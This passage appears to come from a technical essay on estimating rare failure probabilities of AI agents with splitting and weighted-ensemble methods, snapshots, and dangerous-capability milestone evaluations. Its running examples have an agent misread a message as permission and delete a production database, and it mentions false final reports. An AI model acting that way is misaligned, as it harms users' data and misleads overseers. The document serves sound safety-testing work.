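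A zero from extinction is a valid result that the tester must include in the average. In one test by Bréhier and colleagues, with a probability of around 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 100 simulated paths per repetition, 38% of the repetitions returned zero. Leaving those out would have made the average 61% too high. Frequent zeros don't necessarily mean the score is bad. In the same test with another score, only 8% of the repetitions returned zero, but the estimates fluctuated much more.

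The simplest remedy is to use more runs. Walter warns that a version with strict inequality can return an estimate of zero when the chance of getting past a tied value is about one in *N*, so *N* should be many times larger than the reciprocal of the hardest step's probability. Even when the algorithm gets past such a step, the estimate becomes much noisier. In a logic puzzle that Walter used as a test, only about 1% of the candidates at or above some values were strictly above them. With 1,000 candidates, one such step contributes a relative error of about 32%.

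The program can also break ties at random. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 once for each turn, adds it to the turn's whole-number score, and stores it with the turn. A turn rated 6 still ranks above one rated 5, but runs that peaked at 5 now have different maximum levels, so the program retires the lowest few first instead of all of them together. The replacements get another chance to reach 6. Walter uses a similar method. The estimate is still unbiased because the random number can count as part of the full state. Clones can still tie with their parents, so the program needs the same rule for ties as before.

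Bréhier and colleagues also give a variant that avoids extinction under one condition. The clone copies its parent only up to the turn before the parent first exceeded the threshold. The program then draws a new next turn. If the new score is not above the threshold, the program restores the earlier state and redraws the turn until the score is. The clone then continues as usual. Because it drew its own crossing turn, it does not inherit its parent's score at that point.

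The condition is that two such draws have zero probability of receiving the same score. Whole-number scores violate it, because two different turns can both be rated 6. Adding a stored random number to every turn's score fixes this, as long as each attempt draws a new one. Then, if the program scores runs only after their first turn, ties have probability zero, so exactly *k* runs retire in every round and at least one always survives to be cloned.

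The drawback of this variant is the repeated attempts. If one turn in 200 from the saved state gets above the threshold, each clone needs 200 attempts on average, each requiring a model call and perhaps a tool call whose effects the tester must undo. The problem is worst when the parent got ahead by luck, such as when a search result exposed a password. The ordinary algorithm would copy that result along with the rest of the parent's state, but this variant has to repeat the turn until the clone gets similarly lucky.

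## Why any progress score gives an unbiased estimate

The proof is easiest to follow for a single level that the tester fixes in advance. The tester starts *N* runs, and *M* of them get above the level. The tester then replaces each of the others with a clone of a randomly chosen survivor, starting from the survivor's first turn above the level. If *r* of the *N* resulting runs end in failure, the estimate is (*M*/*N*) × (*r*/*N*). If no run gets above the level, the estimate is zero.

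Consider each survivor at the turn where it first got above the level, leaving aside what happened to it later. Survivor *i* is then in some full state *X*ᵢ, from which it fails with probability *q*(*X*ᵢ), the committor. A clone of it fails with the same probability, because it continues from the same state. Each survivor becomes *N*/*M* runs on average, counting itself, so the expected number of failures is *N*/*M* times the sum of the survivors' committors. Putting this into the formula for the estimate gives

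$$E[\hat p \mid X_1,\dots,X_M] = \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q(X_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q(X_i)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the original *N* runs, where each survivor contributes its committor and every other run contributes zero. The expected contribution of an ordinary run is the probability that it gets above the level and then fails. If every failing run gets above the level, this probability is *p*.

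The score affects only where runs are copied. In the password example, it records whether the agent has found the password but not whether it has misread the message. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs find the password. If the agent misread the message in none of those ten, the estimate averages 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ over the random continuations. The average is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ with one misreading and 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ with two. Weighting the average for each number of misreadings by how often that number occurs gives 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, the true failure rate.

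### Thresholds that depend on the runs

The adaptive algorithm sets each threshold from runs that have already finished. This looks like choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, and the proof for a fixed level does not cover it. Bréhier and colleagues note that earlier proofs covered an idealised case in which the score is the committor and each replacement is a new draw from the distribution of runs that reach the threshold. Their own proof treats the level as if it were time and requires neither condition.

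Suppose we raise a level *z* from below the lowest possible score, and at each level read every run up to and including its first turn with a score above *z*. If a run has no such turn, we read it to the end. For the run in the earlier example, with scores 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4, we have read three turns at level 2, three at level 3, five at level 4 and all six at level 5.

A run's maximum level is at or below *z* exactly when we have read the run to its end. We can therefore find the *k*-th smallest maximum level by raising *z* until we have read at least *k* runs to their end. At that point, we have read each surviving run only up to its first turn above *z*. By the Markov property, the survivors' remaining turns have the same distribution as newly sampled ones. Bréhier and colleagues show that the program could even discard these remaining turns and sample them again without changing the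 distribution of the results.

Now give each run a value *v*, the probability that it fails given the turns we have read. This is the committor at the last turn read, or simply 0 or 1 if we have read the whole run. Multiply each run's value by its weight *G* and add up over all runs, retired and current:

$$V = \sum_n G_n v_n$$

Before we read anything, every value is *p* and the weights add up to one, so *V* = *p*. Two operations then change *V*:

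- Raising the level reveals more turns, so the values move up or down. The average change is zero, because a probability updated on new information equals the old probability on average.
- Copying turns a run of weight *G* into *B* runs, where *B* may be random. Each has the weight *G*/*E*[*B*] and the same value *v*, so together they contribute *Gv* on average, as the original run did.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Doob's optional stopping theorem states that a gambler can't change the average outcome by choosing when to stop, provided that the decision uses only the past and the fortune stays within fixed bounds. The proof applies this theorem both to the level within a round, which stops rising at a random threshold, and to the sequence of rounds, whose length is random.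 *V* always lies between 0 and 1 because the total weight is one, so it still has mean *p* when the algorithm stops. Reading the remaining turns then converts *V* into the estimate, whose mean is also *p*.

The algorithm must also end with probability one. If the judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the algorithm can't take more than ten rounds, because each threshold is higher than the last.

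The argument also explains why clones must start strictly above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 because some run peaked at 5. The program could set it there only after the rest of that run had stayed at or below 5. A clone started from the turn rated 5 would get another chance to go higher, even though the program had already used its parent's failure to go higher when it set the threshold.

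### Scores that read the whole transcript

The theorem applies to Markov chains whose score depends only on the current state. But a judge may read more than the agent's full state contains, such as messages that remain only in the tester's log after a compaction.

This is easy to fix by applying the theorem to a larger chain, whose state is the whole history of full states, *H*ₜ = (*X*₀, …, *X*ₜ). Any process is Markov if its state is its entire past, and a score computed from the log is a function of that state. The judge can therefore count the failed commands so far, compare the current plan with the first message, or report the highest danger rating yet. For scoring, a clone inherits its parent's log. Bréhier and colleagues say their framework allows path-dependent scores such as the duration of a path or an integral along it.

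The definition of failure may depend on the history too. Bréhier and colleagues require only that the turns so far determine whether the failure has happened yet. A failure that an auditor can recognise only from the finished run, such as a false final report, counts as happening on the last turn.

### What the proof assumes

The argument relies on five facts about the procedure:

1. The first *N* runs are independent runs of the real agent in the real environment.
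2. Each clone continues with the true distribution of futures, given everything it copied.
3. The scores, the thresholds and the choice of parents use only what has happened so far.
4. The program divides each run's weight by its expected number of copies.
5. Every failing run gets above the final level, or else the estimate includes the retired runs.

A tester can violate the first of these conditions by replacing runs that were interrupted by network errors, because the estimate then applies only to uninterrupted runs. The discarded runs may include the failures the tester wants to measure, such as an agent retrying a half-finished migration after a timeout and destroying the data. Runs that share a live test server aren't independent, because files left by one can change what another does.

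A clone will have the wrong distribution of futures if the program restores its context or environment incorrectly. But "everything it copied" can also include less obvious information about the parent. In the variant that redraws the crossing turn, this includes the fact that the parent got above the threshold on that turn, so the clone must get above it too. If the program accepted the first redraw whatever its score, many clones would fall short of the threshold while carrying the weight of runs that had passed it, and the estimate would be too low.

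The theorem also does not cover the method that Parulekar and Liu use for internal activations. Bréhier and colleagues prove their result for algorithms that can sample a continuation directly, whereas this method makes small random changes that may leave a copy close to its parent. For sequential Monte Carlo, which includes splitting, *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) warns that choosing distributions or settings during the computation may bias the estimate. Its remedy is to run the algorithm once, save the choices, and run it again with those choices fixed.

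The weight rule matters most when a program copies some runs more than others. Suppose 10 of 100 runs survive the first round, and one of them took an unusual route. The program makes 45 clones of that run and 5 of each of the other nine. Counting the originals, there are now 46 copies of the unusual run and 6 of each of the others, so each copy's weight must fall from 0.01 to 0.01/46 or 0.01/6. If the program gave all 100 runs the same weight of 0.001, the unusual route would have a total weight of 0.046, which is 4.6 times the correct 0.01. If the program may also drop runs at random, it must divide by the expected number of copies instead of the actual number. For example, a run that the program keeps with probability one half doubles its weight if it stays.

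### A judge that knows the ending

Giving the judge a finished transcript and asking it to rate every turn breaks the rule that scores use only what has happened so far. A tester may be tempted to do this because a separate judge call for every turn is expensive.

Suppose an agent takes the same harmless first step in every run, then deletes the database on its second turn with probability 1 in 100. A judge that has read the ending rates the first turn 1 in runs that end in deletion and 0 in the others. Suppose one of 100 runs fails. The threshold is 0, so the other 99 retire, and the program replaces them with clones that continue from the failed run's first turn. Every run has the same first turn, so each clone still has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and about one of them does. With the original failure, that makes about 2 failures in 100 runs, so the estimate is about 1/100 × 2/100, or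 2 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging over the number of failures among the first 100 runs gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 34 times lower than the true probability of 1/100.

The program has treated the first turn as a point that only one run in 100 reaches, when every run reaches it. Showing the judge only the transcript up to the turn it is rating fixes this. If the judge rates blocks of five turns to save money, the rating applies to the last turn of the block, and clones must start there or later.

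The same rule applies to choosing parents. The program has already run the survivors to the end, so it could favour those that failed. In the password example, 92% of failed runs contain the misreading. A clone of a randomly chosen failed run, restarted from the moment it found the password, would fail with probability 0.092, compared with 0.0109 for a clone of a randomly chosen survivor. Favouring the failed runs would therefore push the estimate up. The weights can't correct for this under the usual rule, because the expected number of copies must be calculated given only the turns up to the crossing.

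### Failures with low scores

Suppose the agent deletes the database with a cleanup script that the judge rates as routine, and the run never scores above 3. The algorithm retires this run when the threshold reaches 3. If the program counts failures only among the current runs at the end, it misses this one. On average, its estimate equals the probability of failing with a score above the final level. If the judge rates 40% of failures as routine in this way, the estimate is 40% too low on average, and more repetitions won't correct it.

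Two methods avoid this, and both need a check for the failure that does not rely on the judge, such as a query for whether the database still exists. The program can set the score to infinity when the check finds a failure, so that a failed run never retires. Or it can keep the retired runs and add the weights of those that failed. In the earlier example with five runs, suppose that one of the two runs that peaked at 3 had deleted the database. It retired with a weight of 0.16, so adding that weight raises the estimate from 0.069 to 0.229. Neither method counts failures that the check misses.

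### Noisy and retrained scores

An inconsistent judge doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the program scores each turn once and stores the score. The score is then a random part of the history, like the delay of a network response, and the theorem applies to the chain of histories with their scores attached. The scores must not influence the agent, though. For example, a judge that saves its notes in the agent's working directory changes the system being tested.

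Retraining the score is harder to justify. The committor is the ideal score, so it is natural to learn it from data. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor first, then uses the estimate as the score in adaptive multilevel splitting. *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm* (Jacques-Dumas, 2024) instead learns the committor from data that the splitting algorithm generates. The method estimates the probability that a large system of Atlantic currents collapses within a given time, and it gave correct probabilities for a wide range of settings in a simple ocean model.

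Such a score can bias the estimate, depending on when the tester trains it. If the tester retrains it only between complete repetitions, the theorem still applies. The score is then fixed before the second repetition starts, so the second estimate has mean *p* whatever the first one produced. If the tester also chooses the number of repetitions in advance, the average of their estimates is therefore unbiased too.

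Retraining between the rounds of a single repetition is different, because the theorem of Bréhier and colleagues assumes one score throughout. By the time the program retrains, it has run all the current runs to the end, so training on them would fit the new score to the endings of the same runs it is about to rank. A flexible model could memorise those endings, which would bring back the problem of a judge that has seen the ending. It should be safer to train only on the retired runs and on the current runs up to the turn where each got above the last threshold. The martingale argument can probably be extended to this case, but the published theorem does not cover it, and good results in one ocean model don't prove that the estimate is unbiased.

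A tester who wants a guarantee that the estimate is unbiased can adapt the remedy from *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo*. The tester retrains the score as often as necessary in a trial repetition, discards that repetition's estimate, then freezes the score and starts again.

### A shorter proof for weighted ensemble

Weighted ensemble allows the score to change during a repetition, and its proof is simpler. Liu and colleagues give a proof for their single-response version, which sorts partial responses into bins at checkpoints, for example every few tokens. The algorithm then draws a chosen number of children at random from the partial responses in each bin, and all the children continue to the next checkpoint.

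Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of partial response *xᵢ*, and *q*(*xᵢ*) its committor. The proof follows the sum

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, q(x_i)$$

At the start, every response is empty and has committor *p*, so *S* = *p*. Generating more tokens with the original model leaves *S* unchanged on average, for the same reason as before. For the resampling step, let *W_b* be the total weight in bin *b* and *n_b* the number of children drawn from it. The algorithm chooses response *i* as a parent with probability *w*ᵢ/*W_b*, and gives each child a weight of *W_b*/*n_b*. The expected contribution of the bin after resampling is

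$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\, q(x_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\, q(x_i)$$

which is what the bin contributed before. At the last checkpoint the responses are complete, every committor is 0 or 1, and *S* is the estimate. The number of checkpoints is fixed, so the proof doesn't need optional stopping.

The bins and the number of children cancel out, so the program may choose both using any information available up to the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues, for example, sort responses by the model's internal activations early on and by a rating of the text later. A tester could also retrain the score at every checkpoint, because the partial responses have not been continued yet and the score cannot be fitted to their endings.

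The proof also applies to an agent if the full state replaces the partial response and the checkpoints come after fixed numbers of turns. *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* gives a general version for processes in which each step may depend on the entire history, as long as every copy keeps its parent's history. The paper tests this on a random walk over a grid, in which the walker moves to one of the neighbouring points it has visited least. Weighted ensemble estimated that the walker reaches a wall 15 steps to the right before a wall one step to the left in 10.865% of runs, with an uncertainty of 0.015 percentage points. Direct simulation gave 10.854%. In a separate test, on a particle moving between two wells, choosing the number of bins at random before each resampling gave results that agreed with those from fixed bins.

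Liu and colleagues also tried a useless score that assigned bins at random. In their task, a small model continues a children's story, and the rare event is a toxic continuation. For one prompt, about a million direct samples put the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With the random bins, 91% of the repetitions returned zero. The estimates averaged 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the average was within one standard error of the direct result. This agrees with the theorem, but it is a weak test because the estimates were so noisy.

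Both proofs work for any bounded quantity, not just failure, so a tester who changes the definition of failure can reuse the old weighted runs. For another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for the event from 5 to 3, which raised the probability found by direct sampling from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the old samples gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ with one of their activation-based scores. Two methods that had changed the model's sampling distribution to suit the original event gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. With adaptive multilevel splitting, this reuse requires keeping the retired runs, because some may count as failures under the new definition.

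### Ratios are biased

Testers often want to know what failed runs have in common, for example what share contain a misread permission. The natural estimate divides the total weight of the failed runs that contain the misreading by the total weight of all failed runs. This ratio is biased, even though its numerator and denominator are each unbiased. Lopes and Lelièvre state that the bias of such averages is of order 1/*N* when the number of runs *N* is large, so doubling the number of runs roughly halves the bias.

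With few useful runs, the bias can be large. In the password example, the true share is 92%. Suppose that ten runs find the password in each repetition, and that the tester makes so many clones of each that the last stage adds almost no noise. In 35% of repetitions, none of the ten contains the misreading, so the estimated share is zero. If one run contains it, the estimate is 92%, and if two do, it is 96%. The average over repetitions is only 61%, because a repetition that found few failures counts as much as one that found many. The tester should instead add up the weights from all the repetitions and divide once, which gives a ratio that approaches 92% as the number of repetitions grows.

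For the same reason, a failed run picked at random from a single repetition isn't a fair sample of how the agent fails. Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019), in *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting*, analyse a related method that runs independent trials, each starting from one particle. They find that the error in such samples depends crucially on how much the number of final points varies between trials, relative to its average, which is easy to estimate by simulation.

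Comparisons between two versions of an agent have the same problem. The difference between two unbiased estimates is unbiased. But if the estimates are independent, the new version's estimate divided by the old one's is too high on average, and it is undefined whenever the old version's estimate is zero. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates gives a result that is too low on average, and a single estimate of zero makes it meaningless.

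## What a clone must restart from

Saving an agent's full state is laborious, so a tester might save only what the progress score reads and rebuild each clone from that. In the password example, the tester would record only that a run had found the administrator password, then start each clone from a short summary of the broken deployment that includes the password. The summary leaves out the message that some runs misread as permission to change the production system, so every clone deletes the database with probability 0.001, the rate for runs that don't misread the message.

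One run in 100 finds the password, so the estimate averages 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The true rate is 10.9 in 100,000, about 11 times higher.

Adding more clones makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 11 times too low. With 1,000 clones, about one deletes the database, so the tester can at least see that the estimate is noisy. With 100,000, about 100 do, and the last stage adds a random error of only about 10%. Letting the survivors continue with their real transcripts hardly raises the estimate. If ten survivors run alongside 990 rebuilt clones, it averages 1.1 in 100,000.

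The tester has correctly measured a different agent, one that forgets the misreading as soon as it finds the password. If every clone instead restarted from a summary saying that the user had approved changes to production, each would delete the database with probability 0.1, and the estimate would be about nine times too high. Compaction is part of the agent if the agent would have gone through it anyway, but compaction that the tester adds for convenience changes the agent and may drop a prohibition that was keeping the parent safe.

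When is a rebuilt clone good enough? Write *s* for the summary and *R*(*x* | *s*) for the probability that the tester's procedure turns it into the full state *x*. A clone then fails with probability

$$r(s) = \sum_x R(x \mid s)\, q(x)$$

The estimate is unbiased only if *r*(*s*) equals the projected committor *h*(*s*), which is the average chance of failure among ordinary runs that reach the level with summary *s*. In the example, *r* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.0109. If the tester rebuilds clones at several levels, the errors multiply, so three restarts that each halve the chance of going further reduce the estimate to one eighth of the true value.

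### Copying the history or redrawing it

The simplest correct procedure is to copy the parent's full stored state, including any misreading, so the tester doesn't need to know which parts of the history matter.

Alternatively, the tester can redraw whatever the summary leaves out from its correct distribution, given everything the clone keeps. If the levels are fixed beforehand, this is also unbiased, because *R*(*x* | *s*) is then the distribution that defines *h*(*s*). In the password example, the tester would put the misread message and the mistaken plan into a random 10% of the clones, the same share as among ordinary runs that found the password.

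But the tester has to know the 10%. A guess of 5% would make the estimate 45% too low, and a tester who has never noticed the misreading will leave it out. The tester can sample the missing history without knowing its distribution by running the agent from the prompt until a run matches the summary. Here that takes about 100 complete runs for each clone, which uses up as much computation as splitting saves. The redrawn part must also fit the part that the clone keeps. If a clone has the files of one run and the transcript of another, the transcript may describe edits that are not on the disk.

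Redrawing is practical only for the few parts of an agent's environment whose distribution the tester chose, such as a simulated network delay, so copying is the practical choice for the rest.

### The milestone method

Before anyone applied splitting to language models, Mary Phuong and colleagues used a similar product of probabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate how likely an agent was to succeed at a dangerous task. The rare event there is a success instead of a failure, but the mathematics is the same. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the method.

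The tester divides the task into milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, the tester starts the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones and records how often it completes that milestone. The tester then multiplies these rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task. Phuong and colleagues took the starting points from a "golden" solution written by a person.

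A golden solution restarts the agent from a prepared state. In splitting, the second factor is an average over the states in which runs actually passed the first milestone, including the awkward ones. The milestone method measures this factor from a single state that the agent might never produce. In the password example, a tidy human-written transcript ending with the password would contain no misreading, so the estimate would again be 1 in 100,000.

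Højmark and colleagues replaced the golden solution with something close to fixed-level splitting. They drew each starting point at random from the attempts that had passed the previous milestone, and saved the text of the attempt and the number of messages left. Their ten tasks involved puzzles, calculations and short programs, and had two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 attempted the easier ones. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

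They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and the loose grading looked only at the final answer. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 0.392 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
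| Quantities of freon | 2 | 0.556 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Food sales in a spreadsheet | 2 | 0.769 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 0.666 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Modifying a program twice | 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The observed success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for one of ten tasks under strict grading, and for seven when only the final answer was graded. In all seven, the estimate was too low. Højmark and colleagues explain that the agent can often skip milestones or complete them in another order, and the method doesn't count these routes.

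Comparing the two gradings separates this error from any error in restarting. In the scavenger hunt, 79 of the 100 complete runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 passed every milestone on the way. Nobody restarted these runs, so the gap of 33 comes entirely from the definition of success. Splitting avoids this error if it counts every failure, whatever score the run had reached.

The evidence against the restarts themselves is weak. The one miss under strict grading was on the task of modifying a program twice. The interval's upper end was 0.003, and one of 100 complete runs succeeded. If the true rate were 0.003, 100 runs would include at least one success 26% of the time. So restarting from sampled attempts worked about as well as this experiment could show. But nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 20% or more under strict grading, far from the range where splitting is useful.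 A state that matters in only one run out of 1,000 would not have affected the results.

When an agent could not pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues used a second method. At every step, an expert looks through several continuations, ranked by their probability under the model, and picks the first that seems useful. If it has rank *i*, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This is importance sampling with the wrong weights, because the factor is at most one half even when nearly every continuation would work. One of the ten tasks consists of eight easy steps, most of which double a number. The agent completed it in 96% of runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is about (1/2)⁸.

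### From prepared states to full histories

Højmark and colleagues recommended adapting weighted ensemble and other methods from rare event simulation. Liu and colleagues have since done so for single responses, where restarting is easy because the prompt and the tokens generated so far are the whole state.

The milestone method also has a more direct successor, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which addresses what a tester may conclude if the agent fails every attempt from every prepared state. The answer depends on the paper's "transport assumption" that the success rates measured from prepared states are upper limits for the states an agent reaches by itself. The limit must hold after every complete history, which testing the prepared states does not check. The password example violates the assumption because the failure probability is 0.001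 from the prepared state but 0.1 after a history with the misreading.

An average over histories is not enough either, as an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows. Suppose that a hidden condition holds in a share *r* of all deployments, and that the agent passes every milestone when it holds and none when it doesn't. If two milestones are tested separately from fresh starts, each has a success rate of *r*, so the product is *r*². The true probability of passing both is *r*. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the product is 1,000 times too low. Splitting gives the correct probability if the snapshot includes the hidden condition, because every run that passes the first milestone then has the condition, and so do its clones, which makes the second factor 1.

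Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalyse a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone of a four-milestone task. Phuong and colleagues gave a bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for one complete trial. From this result, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The number is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures rely on the transport assumption. Testers can avoid that assumption by cloning states the agent reached by itself, but they need a way to save those states completely.

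### What a snapshot must hold

For an agent with tools, the snapshot has to include everything that can affect a later turn:

- The exact text that the model reads next, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any earlier reasoning that stays in the context. If the provider hides this reasoning from the tester, the snapshot needs whatever reference the provider accepts to bring it back.
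- The scaffold's memory, such as notes, plans, retry counts and the number of turns left.
- Every file that the agent can read or change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, point out that resetting only the context and the working directory misses installed packages.
- Running processes and their memory, including the shell's variables, a test server that the agent started, and jobs that are only half done.
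- The data that remote services hold, such as database rows, open tickets and login sessions.
- The simulated user's side of the conversation, with any private notes that the simulator rereads.
- Clocks and counters. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a network fails if its delay stays too high for a given number of consecutive steps, so the state includes a count of those steps. A clone that restarted the count at zero would fail too rarely.
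- Calls that have started but not yet returned.

All these parts must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two mismatches that occur otherwise. If the tester rolls back only the files, a running process still holds in memory contents that are no longer on the disk. If the tester rolls back only the process, it uses files that have changed after its state was saved. Agent frameworks that reset a code repository with Git while a helper process keeps running have the first problem.

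The safest time to take a snapshot is between turns. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that within a turn, the model may already have committed to several tool calls, so a snapshot taken after the first has no matching context from which the model could continue. If calls are still running, the tester can wait for them to return. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by holding back new calls until the snapshot is complete.

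A clone may start hours after its parent reached the level, because the tester has to finish the other runs first. By then the login may have expired and a website may have changed. If clones fail to log in where their parents succeeded, fewer reach the database and the estimate is too low. A simulated clock that stops while the snapshot is stored solves this for programs inside the test machine. For outside services, the tester needs a local copy whose clock and data are part of the snapshot, and the estimate then applies to an agent using that copy.

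### Fresh randomness

Each clone needs new random draws for everything random that happens after the restart. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* requires a simulator that can resume from a saved state with fresh, independent random inputs. If clones repeated their parent's draws, a thousand of them might provide no more information than one, and the proof for the adaptive algorithm would no longer apply because it assumes independent continuations.

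The seed of a simulated web service is part of the full state, but whether a clone should keep it depends on how the service uses it. If the service generates the contents of each page from the seed on demand, the clone must keep the old seed so that a page the agent has already read looks the same on a second visit. If the service uses the seed only to decide which future requests time out, the clone can correctly use a new seed, because those draws have not yet had any effect.

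Caches can also remove the randomness that separates a clone from its parent. Many test programs store the model's responses and reuse them when a request is repeated. A clone's first request is identical to the one its parent sent at that point, so the clone would receive its parent's next turn unless the tester switched this cache off. A cache of the model's internal computations for the copied text is harmless, because the model still samples new tokens.

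### Which systems suit an unbiased estimate

Several systems published in 2026 can return an agent to an earlier point in a run. Their developers built them for search, training or recovery from mistakes, not for estimating probabilities. SPROUT and DeltaBox help coding agents try several continuations of the same work. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that operate large interactive programs, such as chip design tools. Planarian and Rollback-Induced Reflection (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*) let an agent or its user undo mistakes. DIVERT (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*) searches for failures in customer service.

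| System | What it restores | What it leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | The whole disk and the matching context | Forbids background processes; its search writes the first turn of new branches |
| DeltaBox | Process memory and the files in the task repository | Other files, the operating system kernel, the network proxy and remote services |
| TimeTravelContainer | All processes, memory, files and internal network state of a container | Services outside the container |
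| Planarian | Files, processes and supported changes to remote services | Does not rewind the agent's context, and adds notes on earlier attempts |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | The environment and the context | Keeps a memory of lessons from the abandoned turns |
| DIVERT | Conversation, agent, tools, simulated user and random seed | Replaces the user's next message |

SPROUT's way of saving and restoring runs suits splitting well. It saves the disk and the context after every turn. Every tool call is a shell command that must finish before the turn ends, so no process the agent starts survives into the next turn, and the system doesn't have to save memory. If the deployed agent can start background jobs, this restriction means the test measures a more limited agent.

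After a failed attempt in SPROUT's search, the model reads what went wrong, chooses a turn to return to, and writes a new first turn for the branch. Because the model uses the run's ending to write that turn, the turn's probability is not the same as in an ordinary run. With up to seven such branches after a failed first attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 82.3% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, compared with 46.9% in a single attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that these experiments do not measure unassisted performance. But they designed the restoring layer to work with other search methods, including random branching, so a tester can use it with the splitting algorithm instead of SPROUT's search.

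DeltaBox and TimeTravelContainer copy live processes, so the agent may keep a server or a debugger open across the restart. In DeltaBox, the branches of one task share a virtual machine, and the system isolates only their processes and the files in the task repository. If one clone changes a system-wide configuration file, the file changes for the others too, and the clones are no longer independent. The tester would have to ensure that everything the agent can change is inside the repository. TimeTravelContainer has fewer such gaps, because each branch gets its own processes, files and network state.

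A live copy poses a problem for splitting because it duplicates the state of every random number generator in memory. Two clones of a running simulation will produce the same "random" results until something reseeds them. If a language model also runs inside the container, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues allow, a copy would duplicate the generator that picks the tokens, and the clones could write identical text. With new seeds after each copy, both systems can support an unbiased estimate for agents whose work stays inside the sandbox.

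Planarian is strongest at handling remote services. It intercepts the agent's requests to a database, records the old values of any rows they change, and writes those values back on rollback. However, it doesn't roll back the agent's context, and it adds a note about what earlier attempts led to. An agent that remembers deleting a table, and has just read that this was a mistake, is less likely to delete it again. For splitting, the program that runs the agent would have to restore the saved context and leave out the notes.

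Two other features of Planarian could distort an estimate. First, it rejects any request to a remote service that it doesn't know how to undo, so if deleting the whole database is one of those requests, the failure cannot happen during the test. Second, a branch that runs in parallel loses access to services that can only undo changes, because its edits would interfere with those of other branches. The tester would have to run clones that need these services one after another, rolling back the changes before each.

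Yu and colleagues rewind the context but deliberately keep a separate memory of what the agent learned from the abandoned turns. The model reads this memory before each action, so the memory is part of the full state. Restoring everything except the memory produces an agent that never existed at that point in the original run. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points, which helps users and directly measures how much the restart changes the agent's behaviour. The method is unsuitable for an unbiased estimate unless the tester also restores the old memory.

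DIVERT takes a nearly ideal snapshot before each message from the simulated user. A model then reads the whole conversation and picks the message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. DIVERT generates three alternatives to that message and continues with the one least similar to the original. With the same number of conversations, this found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for complete runs. These figures measure how efficiently the search finds failures. They can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how likely the simulator was to send the chosen message. To use DIVERT's snapshots for splitting, the tester would replace the saved seed with a new one and let the simulator draw its own next message.

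### A control test for restoring

On any system, a control test can show whether restoring a run changes its behaviour. The tester snapshots an ordinary run at a random turn and lets the run continue. Later, the tester restores the snapshot and runs a clone from it with fresh randomness. If the snapshot holds the full state, the clone's outcome has the same distribution as the original run's.

The tester must choose the turn before the run begins, for example by drawing a number between 1 and 50 and skipping runs that end sooner. Choosing a random turn from the finished transcript biases the test, because the choice then depends on how long the run lasted. Suppose that half of all runs end on the second turn and the rest end on the fourth. A short run can be restored only after its first turn, and a long one after any of its first three. Even with perfect snapshots, two thirds of the clones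 would be long, compared with half of the original runs, and the tester would wrongly suspect the snapshots.

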